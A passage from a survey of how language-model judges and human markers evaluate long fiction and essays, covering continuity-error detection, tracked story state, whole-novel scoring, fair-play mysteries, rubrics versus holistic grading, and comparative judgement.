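The conflicting passages are much closer together for some of these errors than for others. When a story slips from one narrative perspective to another, the two passages are on average 4.7 percent of the story's length apart. The average gap is 31 percent for contradictions about geography and 30 percent for those about dates and seasons. An editor can catch a change of perspective by reading a single chapter, but to notice that a town's location has changed, they need to remember where it was at the start.

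Li and colleagues report that contradictions cluster between 40 and 60 percent of the way through a story, and that the facts they contradict cluster between 15 and 30 percent. Their averages for individual kinds of error are mostly a little earlier. Two passages picked at random would fall, on average, one third and two thirds of the way through, so the reported contradictions come earlier than expected by chance. Models may make fewer mistakes once the cast and setting are fixed, or the checker may miss more contradictions in the later part of a long text. The positions alone can't show which explanation is right.

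### When longer stories seem to have fewer errors

Evidence from longer stories points to the checker. Up to about 10,000 words, the number of reported errors grows roughly in proportion to length, so dividing by length looks fair. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, a paper from September 2026, found that this breaks down beyond that range. They had one AI writing system produce stories from 20 prompts at three lengths, and a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judge each story in full:

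| Story length | Contradictions reported per story | Per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 words | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 words | 9.3 | 0.91 |

By this measure, the longest stories are about twice as consistent as the shortest. That is hard to believe, because each new sentence in a long story has more earlier material to contradict. If every pair of passages had the same small chance of clashing, the number of contradictions would grow with the square of the length, so doubling the length would double their density. Wan and Chen conclude that the judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text, so the measured density falls even when the writing is no better.

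A further test makes it unlikely that memory is the cause. Wan and Chen inserted pairs of contradictory statements into stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. The second statement was always near the end, and the first was up to about 101,000 words earlier. The judge reported all 120 contradictions, 119 of them under the right heading. This is a big change from the models of early 2025, although the inserted statements were blunt and conspicuous. With a weaker judge, detection fell from 93 percent in the shorter stories to 53 percent in the longer ones. The stronger judge tended to object to inserted text even when there was no contradiction. Of 24 control pairs that did not conflict, it reported a quarter as the type of contradiction being tested, and most of the rest as some other fault, usually a shift of style.

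So a strong judge can connect two statements a whole novel apart, but its list is incomplete when it must report everything wrong with the novel at once. Wan and Chen's remedy is to give the judge the whole story but limit each check to a fixed amount of text. They place a marker roughly 10,000 words before the end, and the judge reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting statements falls after the marker. Ought divided the reading as well as the checking, and its judges lost the context.

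Keeping the context means more reading. To check a 100,000-word novel completely in ten such windows, judges would have to read 10,000 words, then 20,000, and so on up to 100,000, a total of 550,000 words. Wan and Chen judged only the last window of each story.

Wan and Chen's figures also show how much a density depends on the judge. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote stories of about 10,000 words in one go, they counted 5.4 errors per 10,000 words, nearly 50 times the ConStory-Bench figure for the older GPT-5. Both counts follow the benchmark's released code, which counts the types of error in a story, so ten contradictions of one type count once. A newer model from the same company is very unlikely to write 50 times worse, and Wan and Chen used a different judge, different instructions and only one of the benchmark's four kinds of prompt. In a trial on 20 stories, just marking every chapter for checking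 nearly tripled the number of reports without making them less reliable. Densities can be used to rank writers when the judge and story length are the same, but they should not be read as the number of errors in a story.

### Story bibles and script supervisors

Publishers and film crews have long relied on written records to keep stories consistent. A *story bible* lists the characters, places, rules and past events of a series, so that several writers can work on it without rereading everything. A copy editor keeps a similar sheet of names, ages, eye colours and dates for a novel. Film crews shoot scenes out of order, so a *script supervisor* notes and photographs the details of each take, such as which hand held the glass and how far the candle had burned down. When the crew returns to the scene weeks later, the supervisor compares the set with those notes.

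Such a record helps with fixed facts in the same way that dates help with a timeline. If the bible gives the heroine green eyes and every chapter matches the bible, no two chapters can contradict each other about her eyes. Checking 40 chapters against the bible takes 40 comparisons, while checking every pair of chapters would take 780. As with the dates, somebody still has to compare every chapter with the record.

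Many facts are supposed to change, however. Wounds heal and letters pass from hand to hand. A single list is not enough for these facts, so the record has to give the state of the story at the end of every chapter. A judge with chapter 12 and the entries for chapters 11 and 12 can then check that the chapter starts from the state in the first entry and leads to the state in the second. If every chapter passes, the recorded facts are consistent through the whole story. Simon described this situation, in which the other parts matter only through a summary that the judge also has.

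### Tracked story state

Wan and Chen built a writing system, NSTAgent, that keeps this kind of record automatically. After each chapter, the language model updates three lists. The first gives every character's current location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. The second contains past events that may matter later, and the third contains unresolved setups, such as a planted clue or an announced confrontation. The model writes the next chapter from the outline and these lists, and can search or reread earlier chapters when it needs exact wording.

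Wan and Chen compared it with a system that followed the same outline but kept only a summary, rewritten after every chapter. At 10,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna made about as many errors with either system. At 100,000 words, it made 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words with the lists and 9.4 with the summary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 7.2 with the lists and 11.8 with the summary. Using the lists instead of the summary reduced DeepSeek's confusions over names from 0.75 to 0.19 and its mismatched physical descriptions from 1.32 to 0.65. Rewriting a summary easily loses or alters such details, which a snapshot can keep exactly.

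The lists were only part of the reason. In a test at 20,000 words, DeepSeek's error density rose from 8.4 to 9.4 without the lists, and to 9.8 when it had the lists but couldn't search and reread earlier chapters. Returning to the original text mattered at least as much as having a good record of it. Ou and Lapata found something similar when they let models consult the source while merging summaries.

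NSTAgent's lists can't fully guarantee consistency, because the model that writes a chapter also writes the update to the lists, and no independent judge compares the two. If chapter 12 gets a character's eye colour wrong and the model copies the mistake into the snapshot, every later chapter can agree with the snapshot and still contradict chapter 5. The model could correct earlier chapters but did so at most about twice per novel. The lists mainly helped it avoid errors as it wrote.

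An abandoned storyline leaves no pair of conflicting sentences to point to, because the fault is something missing from the rest of the book. A list of open promises makes the absence visible, since any entry left after the last chapter is either a loose end or a promise the writer forgot to cross off. NSTAgent's finished 100,000-word novels still had about nine such entries each. With GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent left 1.90 abandoned plot elements per 10,000 words, nearly as many as the 1.94 with the running summary. The system recorded the promises but accepted a final chapter that left them open. Heng's agents likewise overspent until the software enforced the limit.

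### Contradictions the author intended

A checker can correctly notice that two passages conflict but wrongly conclude that the story has a flaw. In one fairy tale in FlawedFictions, trolls invade Halvor's house every Christmas Eve until a traveller's white bear chases them away. A year later, a troll asks Halvor whether he still has his big cat, meaning the bear, and he answers that she is lying at home under the stove with seven kittens, all fiercer than she is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a continuity error because the bear belonged to the traveller, but Halvor is bluffing. A second copy of the model, given the finding to verify, agreed with it.

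Ahuja and colleagues tested this weakness more directly. They took the stories with planted errors, had GPT-4o add context that explained each contradiction away, and used the repaired stories as the error-free half of the test. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did much worse on this version than on the original. Nobody verified the repairs, so some of the drop may come from explanations that didn't work. Still, the drop suggests that the models often flagged the apparent contradiction without taking the explanation into account. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker cannot tell a surprise ending or deliberately withheld information from a mistake.

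A story bible can account for lying characters by recording who says what. In Ryunosuke Akutagawa's story "In a Grove", witnesses give contradictory testimony about a killing, but the entries "the bandit says that he killed the man" and "the dead man's ghost says that he killed himself" are consistent. If a novel has a single narrator, however, this method attributes every statement in it to that narrator, so no contradiction can count as the author's error. Someone has to decide how far to trust the narrator before recording what is true in the story. The clues may be a slip in chapter 3 and a confession in the last chapter, so this decision needs a reader who knows the whole book.

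## Can the arc of a whole novel be scored?

A novel can be free of contradictions and still fail as a story. For example, a woman might inherit a lighthouse and spend thirty chapters repairing it. Every date and eye colour agrees, but nothing she does in one chapter affects the next. The novel lacks an *arc*, the course of change from beginning to end in the characters' situation and in what the reader expects.

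Novelists build an arc in several ways. They raise a question or introduce an object in an early scene, then answer the question or use the object in a later one. They write turning points, where an event or a discovery sends the story in a new direction. They control the pacing by deciding how much space each stage gets. They can also use a late revelation to change what earlier scenes mean. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, gives the example of *Pride and Prejudice*, where Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth but fits the clues Austen has already planted about Wickham's evasiveness. A judge who reads only the chapter in which Wickham charms Elizabeth can't tell whether his evasive answers are a clue or loose writing.

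Publishers divide this work between two kinds of editor. A copy editor corrects the language line by line and checks names and dates. A developmental editor works earlier, reads the whole manuscript, and usually replies with a long letter, which may advise the author to start the story later, merge two characters, move a revelation or cut a subplot. A developmental editor who says the middle drags is reporting the book's effect on one reader, and another editor may disagree.

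### Six hundred novels and their readers

*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) tested whether language models can predict how readers will rate a whole novel. Its benchmark, LongStoryEval, covers 600 novels averaging 121,000 tokens and published between 2024 and January 2025. It includes each novel's average Goodreads rating and a total of 340,000 reader reviews. The books were too new to be in the tested models' training data, so the models could not draw on memorized opinions of them.

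A language model extracted more than 1,000 aspects that reviewers mentioned, and Yang and Jin grouped them under eight criteria. Five are about the book itself: plot and structure, characters, writing, setting, and themes. The other three are about the reader's experience: emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book met expectations.

They then compared three ways of scoring a long book:

- *Averaging chapters*: the model scores each chapter, with a summary of the plot so far, and the book's score is the average.
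- *Updating*: the model reads one chapter at a time and revises its verdict on the book after each.
- *Judging a summary*: the model scores a plot summary, an analysis of the characters and a few excerpts that show the style.

They also had models read the entire text and score it in one pass, which was possible only for books that fit within 128,000 tokens.

Yang and Jin used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well each procedure ranked 150 test books. The correlation is the number of pairs of books that the model and the readers put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for guessing. Their table multiplies it by 100. The last column below converts the correlations for GPT-4o and the trained model into the share of pairs each put in the same order as the readers did, assuming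 no ties.

| Procedure | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v2.5 | Pairs in readers' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (shorter books only) | 5.5 | 4.8 | 53% |
| Averaging chapters | 15.2 | 15.1 | 58% |
| Updating | 10.9 | 11.6 | 55% |
| Judging a summary | 13.4 | 14.4 | 57% |
| Small model trained on reviews | 27.7 | | 64% |

Judging by parts beat the single reading, but all the correlations are low. Scores unrelated to the readers' ratings would still typically produce a correlation of about 5 or 6, positive or negative, in a test on 150 books. The single reading did no better than that, and it was tested on fewer books. The differences between the three piecewise procedures are also small, though averaging chapters beat updating for all six models tested with both.

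### Why an average of chapters can win

Averaging did best, which is odd because an average ignores order. A novel that starts brilliantly and collapses can get the same average as one that starts badly and ends brilliantly. The summary of earlier chapters helps a judge recognize a payoff, but a judge of chapter 4 can't know whether a locked room introduced there will matter later.

The advantage of averaging chapter scores may come partly from having more judgments, rather than from a better view of the book. Many qualities readers care about, such as lively characters, run through the whole book, so each chapter is a fresh sample of them. Yang and Jin found that GPT-4o's scores varied considerably when it judged the same text again, and they averaged five runs to reduce the noise. For a 40-chapter novel, five runs of chapter scoring give 200 scores to average, while five single readings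 give 5.

In single readings, the models also often wrote critiques that could have fitted many novels, even when Yang and Jin asked them to summarize the book before scoring it. These models' training data ended before 2024, and a single reading is the procedure most likely to benefit from later improvements. Wan and Chen's judge, for example, could connect contradictory statements a whole novel apart. But spotting a planted contradiction is a much narrower task than judging an arc, and it is hard to find a repeat of Yang and Jin's comparison using models from 2026.

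The small trained model, NovelCritique, has 8 billion parameters and works from summaries. Yang and Jin trained it on 176,000 reviews of the 450 books outside the test set. Its base model, Llama 3.1-8B, scored 12.4 with summaries, so training more than doubled the correlation. Some of that gain may have little to do with reading the story, because NovelCritique also receives each book's title, genres and premise, and may have learned which kinds of book Goodreads users rate highly.

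A Goodreads average is an imperfect standard. People mostly choose books they expect to like, and fans of different genres may use the scale differently. The average also contains no separate mark for plot, so Yang and Jin compared each model's plot score with the overall rating. GPT-4o's plot scores had a correlation of 14.3 with that rating when it averaged chapters and 15.3 when it judged summaries, but neither figure measures how well it judged the plot. Yang and Jin conclude that plot and characters influence ratings more than prose or setting do. But the same pattern would appear if the models were better at judging plot and characters than prose.

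The models' reviews were also too positive. Readers gave the fantasy romance *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 out of 5. GPT-4o gave its plot 3.5 and described the storytelling as well paced. NovelCritique also gave the plot 3.5, but its review criticized slow pacing and confusing jumps between characters. When Yang and Jin told models to list both strengths and weaknesses, the reviews became too critical.

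Judges do better on short fiction. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues tested judges on pairs of stories from Reddit. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with human preferences 73 percent of the time, and judges trained for the task reached 78 percent. The readers and the choice of pairs differ from those in LongStoryEval, so length is only one possible reason for the gap.

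### Good sentences, weaker plots

A more direct way to study structure is to ask people to score it separately. In *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this for 500 stories, half in English and half in Chinese. The stories are 3,000 to 20,000 words or Chinese characters long, so they are shorter than novels.

They used ten metrics. Narrative complexity, creativity and emotional resonance concern the story as a whole. The others are plot, character, setting, grammar, fluency, variety of language and overall quality. For plot, character and setting, the readers also marked specific merits and faults, many of which a developmental editor would look for. The faults include continuity errors, unresolved subplots, unexplained changes in a character's beliefs, and settings that serve only as decoration.

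Two trained readers scored each story from 1 to 5 without being told who or what had written it. These are some of the averages for the English stories:

| Who wrote the story | Grammar | Plot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award-winning authors | 4.90 | 4.40 | 4.60 |
| Other human authors | 4.83 | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-4o, from the outline of a human story | 4.86 | 3.52 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4o | 4.83 | 3.11 | 2.91 |
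| LongWriter, a smaller model | 4.73 | 2.71 | 2.50 |

The grammar scores are almost the same for every group, but the plot scores differ. Checking only the sentences would therefore miss most of the difference between GPT-4o and the prizewinners. The stories GPT-4o wrote from human outlines scored better than its other stories, which suggests that some of its trouble was in planning, though the comparison is inexact because the other stories covered more genres.

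The readers also highlighted well and badly written passages. Good passages appeared throughout the human stories but were concentrated in the first 40 to 60 percent of the text in the two models' stories. Wang and colleagues call this a "high-starting, low-ending" pattern and attribute it partly to later chapters overlapping too much with earlier ones. GPT-4o's stories declined even though it had outlined a climax and a resolution before it started writing.

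The readers agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This is some evidence that people can score structure consistently in stories short enough to read in one sitting. But the stories ranged from prizewinners to weak machine output, and readers agree more easily when the differences in quality are that large.

Ten language models then scored the same stories, each reading the whole text at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for overall quality had the highest average correlation with human scores, at 0.47 in English and 0.48 in Chinese. For plot, character and setting, no model's correlation exceeded 0.34, partly because of the instructions. Wang and colleagues had asked the models to identify merits and faults from the list before scoring these three metrics. When they asked for a score without this step, Claude's correlation in English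 rose from 0.31 to 0.45 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.33 to 0.47, although a score alone gives an author less guidance.

Another problem for automatic scoring is that GPT-4o gave machine-written stories higher ratings than the human readers did, especially the ones it had written.

### Turning a story into a curve

Elkins, a literary scholar, has worked with Jon Chun since 2018 on *sentiment arcs*, which describe the shape of a story, as a score of 3 for plot does not. A program rates how positive or negative the language is in each segment of a book and smooths the ratings into a curve. Elkins reports finding such curves in hundreds of novels, including some with very little plot. The curve for Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has clear peaks and valleys, which belong to several different characters.

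The program judges small pieces of the book and keeps the results in order, so they form a curve for the whole book. Shuffling the chapters would change the curve but not the average. Errors in judging the pieces can still affect the curve. According to Elkins, Chun found that models reported to be over 97 percent accurate on short texts were much less stable when recovering the arc of a long narrative. More recent models do significantly better.

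A sentiment arc doesn't by itself show whether a novel is good, since a bad novel can have dramatic peaks too. It also rates each scene only by the words in that scene. If readers later learn that a murderer chose a victim at a cheerful dinner party, they will see the party differently, but its score will stay the same.

Elkins also cites a study by Tian and colleagues that compared human and machine stories by their arcs, turning points and emotional intensity. The machine stories were uniformly positive and had less tension. When the researchers explicitly included such features in the writing process, performance improved by more than 40 percent.

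### Measuring fair play in a mystery

Detective fiction offers a rare chance to measure how an ending changes the meaning of earlier scenes, because the ending supplies a correct answer. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, the narrator, Dr Sheppard, is the murderer. A moved chair seems unimportant at first, but it points to where Sheppard hid a dictaphone to fake his alibi. Critics call a mystery *fair play* if its clues give readers a real chance of solving it but the solution is still hard to guess.

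Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, express this in terms of readers who assign a probability to each suspect. Suppose there are four suspects and every reader starts by giving each a 25 percent chance. We can measure a reader's ignorance as the number of times we would have to halve certainty to reach the probability they give the real culprit. At 25 percent that is 2 bits, at 50 percent 1 bit, and at 12.5 percent 3 bits. (The formal measure averages over the stories an author might have written.)

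Now suppose that the clues lead a brilliant reader from 25 to 50 percent while false trails lead a gullible one down to 12.5 percent. The brilliant reader is 1 bit better off than at the start and the gullible one 1 bit worse off, so the gap between them is 2 bits. Wagner and colleagues prove the general rule

surprise + clue effectiveness ≤ intelligence gap,

where surprise is how far the story has misled a reader, clue effectiveness is how much a brilliant reader has learned, and the intelligence gap is the difference between what the two have learned. A reader as good as the brilliant one has no gap, so useful clues can't leave that reader badly misled. For one person to enjoy both the surprise and the logic, they have to be misled while reading and see what the clues meant only after the revelation.

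To score this, Wagner and colleagues had readers name the most likely culprit after every paragraph. Twenty people served as ordinary readers, and the language model o3-mini served as the gullible reader, with instructions to ignore the possibility of misdirection. The fair-play score is the share of paragraphs after which the people were right minus the share after which the gullible reader was right.

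Christie's Hercule Poirot stories scored 0.33 and Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories 0.07. People identified the culprit more often in the Holmes stories, but so did the gullible reader, because those stories mislead less. This matches the critics' view of Christie as the master of misdirection. But the result is based on only five Poirot and six Holmes stories, and a Holmes story is often about how the crime was done rather than who did it.

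The 54 machine-written stories that people read averaged 0.13. Wagner and colleagues tested models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that newer and larger models were not consistently better at fair play. How surprising a story was did not correlate significantly with how coherent it was, as measured with language models. The rankings are uncertain because there were only ten stories per model.

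The measure has so far correlated only weakly with readers' ratings of surprise, coherence and fairness, with significant correlations ranging from 0.11 to 0.25. Hindsight bias may explain some of the mismatch, since people can feel that an ending was predictable even when the clues never supported it. The machine stories were also only 25 paragraphs long, and each had one main false suspect. The method would be hard to apply to a family saga or a romance, where readers may know the ending from the start and there is no culprit to name.

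### Why arcs may be hard for AI

Elkins connects these difficulties in what she calls the AI-fiction paradox. AI companies have taken legal risks to train on huge collections of books, including thousands of novels, yet their models still struggle to write compelling long fiction. She attributes this to three things fiction requires. Plot events should be surprising when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. Later events should change the importance of earlier details. And an author has to coordinate emotion at every level, from word choice to the shape of the book. A model that writes from start to finish without revising is poorly placed to meet these requirements, because it can't go back and plant a clue.

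Some evidence fits her argument, such as models' trouble with whole-book claims in NoCha. *Too Long, Didn't Model*, by Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, tested whether models can summarize a novel's plot and keep track of its world. According to Elkins, none of the seven models remained stable beyond 64,000 tokens. She also cites a study of 11,800 stories written by GPT-4o-mini, most of which follow the same plot: someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition.

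None of this isolates the causes Elkins proposes. She acknowledges that the benchmarks test understanding, not the ability to create surprise or inevitability. The 11,800 stories came from one small model and one prompt, and in her lab's work on complete AI-written novels, the same model produced very different fiction depending on how people used it. She warns that claims about what a model cannot do may really be claims about how people prompted it. There is also evidence that models do some planning ahead, but it covers a line or two, not a chapter. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model writing a rhyming couplet represents possible rhyme words internally before it begins the line, then builds the line to reach one of them.

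Outlining and revision can make up for some of what a single pass lacks. Elkins suggests having a system produce several complete versions of a plot and keep the one that best combines surprise with inevitability. Automating that choice would require an automatic judge that can identify the better version. In Yang and Jin's test, the best automatic judge ranked two novels in the same order as readers about 64 percent of the time.

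## Does scoring separate criteria reproduce the judgment of the whole?

The eight criteria that Yang and Jin used for novels form a *rubric*, a fixed list of criteria that a judge scores separately and then combines. A rubric divides a work by its qualities instead of its pages. The judge may read a whole essay before scoring its structure, but the separate scores can still leave out how the essay's qualities relate to each other. Teachers have marked with rubrics for decades, and AI companies now use them to grade and train language models.

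Most rubrics combine the scores in a weighted sum. If x1 to xn are the scores on n criteria and w1 to wn are their weights, then

total = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn.

Suppose argument counts for 50 percent of an essay's grade, sources for 30 and style for 20. An essay that scores 4, 3 and 5 gets a total of 3.9 (0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 5). Anyone who uses this formula assumes that an extra point for sources is worth the same however good the argument is, and that going from 1 to 2 on any criterion is worth as much as going from 4 to 5.

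### Two essays with the same scores

Anna and Ben each write an essay arguing that their town should close its high street to cars because the shops would gain customers. Both argue clearly, write well and cite reliable studies. Anna's studies measure trade in streets that have closed to cars. Ben's measure noise, which nobody disputes, and he offers no evidence about trade. A marker gives both essays 4 for argument, 4 for quality of sources and 4 for style, but a reader who wants to know whether to close the street will prefer Anna's.

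No choice of weights can separate the two essays, and neither can a more complicated formula, because both essays have the same scores. The rubric needs another term, w4x4, where x4 is a score for how well the sources support the main claim. This term is easy to add once someone has noticed the problem, but a relation between any other criteria might matter just as much in the next essay. Six criteria form 15 pairs, or 57 combinations counting larger groups, and twelve criteria form 4,083 combinations. Most will never matter, but the designer has to guess which will before seeing the essays.

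In other cases the scores contain the necessary information, but adding them up loses it. With equal weights, an essay with 5 for argument and 1 for sources has the same total as one with 3 for each. A reader who thinks a brilliant argument is worth little without support will prefer the second essay. Adding the product of the two scores to the formula would reflect this *interaction*, since the product is 5 for the first essay and 9 for the second.

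A sum also has no thresholds for individual criteria. An essay on the wrong topic might get 1 out of 5 for relevance and 5 on four other criteria, and so average 4.2. A marker who wants to fail it needs a *conjunctive* rule, which requires a minimum score on every criterion. Ought's weakest-link rule was conjunctive. Under a *disjunctive* rule, a work passes if it scores high enough on any one criterion.

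### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, doubts that better formulas can solve the problem. He calls grading with preset criteria *indeterminate*, meaning that the criteria and the rule for combining them cannot always produce the right grade by themselves. More information would clarify a vague criterion, but indeterminacy is a fault in the method, so the remedy is to change the method or pose a different problem.

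Sadler developed his argument in conversations with university teachers, who described essays that seemed brilliant but did not excel on every criterion, and others that scored well throughout but seemed mediocre. Sometimes a teacher could name the merit that the list left out but couldn't give credit for it, because students had been promised that only the listed criteria would count. Teachers commonly responded by adjusting the separate scores until the total matched the grade they already thought was right. Scores adjusted this way can't be used to check the grade, even though they appear to be its basis.

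Longer lists help only up to a point. Published rubrics for essays usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had earlier collected more than 50 without exhausting the possibilities. He proposes that a list is sufficient only if nobody can find or write an outstanding work that falls short on some criterion, or a work that is strong on all the criteria but not of high quality. Some merits may be impossible to put into words beforehand, and an expert recognizes them only from experience with many examples.

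Sadler's evidence shows that scoring separate criteria and judging the whole can produce different grades, but it doesn't show which grade is wrong. He gives no figures for how often they differ. The teachers generally trusted their overall impressions, but Sadler acknowledges that these can include a liking for the student or relief after a run of poor essays, and that markers tend to become more lenient or more severe as they work through a large pile. He also exempts some technical work from his argument. If a method for solving a class of problems only has to be effective, efficient and robust, those three criteria fully define its quality.

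In some prediction tasks, fixed weighted sums match or beat experts, even when the weights are equal. Researchers can check those predictions against what later happens, but an essay's quality has no later outcome to fit the weights to. A university could fit them to teachers' overall grades, but then the rubric would depend on the judgments it was supposed to replace.

### Moore's organic unities and Sibley's delicate vase

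The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar point about value in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He called a whole an *organic unity* if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, and so does bare consciousness, but that the conscious enjoyment of a beautiful object is among the best things there are. Moore still used a kind of sum, in which he added a value for the combination itself to the values of the parts. The extra score that separates Anna's essay from Ben's plays the same role.

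One reply is that Moore's principle doesn't specify how large the extra value is. If it is small for most essays, as the interactions are in Simon's nearly decomposable systems, a weighted sum will rank most of them correctly. So the principle shows that a rubric can fail, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

Frank Sibley argued in "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959) that no list of features that a person can recognize without taste is enough to prove that a word such as "graceful", "delicate" or "unified" applies. One vase may be delicate because of its pale colours and thin lines, while another with both features is insipid. Similarly, a novel can have a turning point in every act and no loose ends, yet still not be unified.

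This objection is much stronger against checklists than against most rubrics. A marker can count sources or turning points without taste, but giving an essay 4 out of 5 for coherence requires the kind of judgment Sibley had in mind. With such a rubric, the only step that doesn't require taste is adding up the scores.

### Do markers agree more with a rubric?

Experiments have had mixed results on whether *analytic marking*, which gives separate scores and combines them, makes markers more consistent than *holistic marking*, which gives a single overall grade. The results are mixed partly because researchers use "analytic" to mean different things. Supporters of rubrics often claim that rubrics improve consistency, since separate scores should leave less room for personal impressions.

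Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, randomly assigned 24 teachers to one of two ways of grading four pupils, each of whom had written four short texts in English as a foreign language. Thirteen teachers graded each text during the semester and then gave each pupil a final grade. The other eleven received all the texts at once and gave only a final grade. Agreement on the final grades was 66 percent among the teachers who had graded each text and 46 percent among the others. The two groups justified their grades in much the same way. The higher agreement is evidence for judging by parts, although four pupils is a small sample. It is weaker evidence about rubrics, because the teachers divided each pupil's work into texts, not criteria.

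*Analytic or holistic?* (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021) repeated the comparison with 74 teachers of English or mathematics. Analytic grading again produced more agreement, but the difference was statistically significant only in English. When explaining their grades, the holistic graders referred to criteria more often than the analytic graders, who often mentioned only grade levels.

*Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking* had the opposite result. Four teachers in Tunisia scored 24 essays with a holistic scale and then with a scale that had several separate traits, which is closer to the usual rubric. They agreed more with each other when they used the holistic scale. With only four teachers, one unusual marker could have caused much of the difference.

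Examiners may disagree about longer, more complex work even when they share criteria. *Same grade for different reasons, different grades for the same reason?* (2024), an interview study of undergraduate thesis examiners, says it is widely acknowledged that common criteria and standards do not make thesis grades consistent. Examiners understand the rubric differently and have their own views of what makes a good thesis.

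Markers who agree on a total can also disagree about the scores that went into it. Three criteria scored from 1 to 5 allow 125 possible sets of scores. Only one of them adds up to 15, but 19 add up to 9, so two markers can easily reach the same middling total from different scores. Sadler reports that markers often agree on a grade while differing substantially on the criteria. This matters little if the university needs only a grade, but a student who wants to know what to improve will get contradictory advice.

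### When one score affects the others

In the *halo effect*, a judge's opinion of one quality affects their scores for others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, when he found that officers who rated a man highly on one trait tended to rate him highly on unrelated ones. In an essay, fluent prose can make the reasoning look better than it is. If the effect is strong, six separate scores may contain little more information than one overall impression.

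Singer and LeMahieu found in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores* that average scores differed significantly depending on whether markers gave the holistic score before or after the analytic ones. When the same marker gives both kinds of score, either may influence the other, so comparing them is a poor test of whether a rubric reproduces holistic judgment.

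Asking smaller questions does not remove these difficulties. Dycke, Zečević and colleagues (2024), in *STRICTA*, interviewed two experienced biomedical researchers and broke the assessment of a scientific paper into 45 connected steps. Later steps used the answers to earlier ones, so the procedure can represent interactions that a weighted sum leaves out. About 40 biomedical researchers and students then assessed 22 papers this way. Their agreement on the yes-or-no steps was only 0.42 (Krippendorff's alpha). Differences in prior knowledge were a major source of disagreement, and a paper's writing style strongly affected the final verdict.

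### Comparing whole scripts in pairs

In *comparative judgement*, judges see two whole scripts at a time and decide which is better, without scoring separate criteria. A statistical model then places every script on a scale so that the distances between scripts fit the judges' choices. In the common version, a script has about a 73 percent chance of being judged better than one a unit below it, and about an 88 percent chance if the gap is two units. Judges can take unlisted merits and interactions between criteria into account without having to describe them.

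The usual measure of reliability is *scale separation reliability*, which estimates how much of the variation in scripts' scores is real rather than due to error, with 1 meaning no error. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, analysed 49 assessments and found that reaching a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per script, and reaching 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, drew on 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons are generally enough. They found that the measure can stand in for agreement between judges, but advised researchers to require at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

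The reliability figures are less trustworthy if the software chooses each pair based on the results so far. This *adaptive* method mostly pairs scripts that seem similar in quality, which should reduce the number of comparisons needed. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability estimate. Even random data could give values above 0.8. A high figure from an adaptive study therefore doesn't prove that the judges saw real differences in quality.

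A ranking can be reliable and still reflect the wrong qualities. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, criticize the idea that the method is valid simply because it pools the views of experts. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, agree that this would be a weak argument, but reply that they and their colleagues have tested validity directly. They report positive and often high correlations between comparative judgement results and rubric scores or earlier grades. In mathematics, numeracy predicted the results for both primary and secondary pupils, while writing ability predicted them only for primary pupils. In one study, expert judges said that "originality and flair" had counted in a script's favour, which many mark schemes would omit. Most of this evidence is from mathematics.

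With long legal answers, presentation seems to have mattered more. Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026), in *Beyond reliability*, had nine examiners make adaptive comparisons of 107 law papers that already had ordinary grades. Reliability was 0.89 in climate law and 0.85 in tax law. The course coordinators then divided the rankings into grades, and over 90 percent of papers were within one grade of the original, but fewer than half matched exactly. One tax paper rose from C to A. Two reviewers who hadn't seen either grade found it very clearly structured but superficial, and placed it at a strong D and a weak C.

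A reviewer then looked for patterns in the papers whose grade had changed. Of the 26 that rose, 13 were notably readable and 4 were hard to read. Of the 25 that fell, none was notably readable and 17 were hard to read. The original grades were also holistic, each given by one examiner with a guide, so they can't show whether a rubric would have done better.

The examiners may not have read the papers in full, either. In climate law, four of the five typically took about 90 seconds or less to compare two papers of 1,000 to 3,000 words each, and two of them took around 20 seconds. Examiners saw each paper about three times on average (90 × 2 ÷ 59), so they may have remembered some of them, but some admitted to reading only in part. An examiner who has read only part of each paper cannot make a holistic judgment of either. Haste is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because four of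 the six papers that moved by two grades came from tax law, where examiners had to justify each choice and most took much longer.

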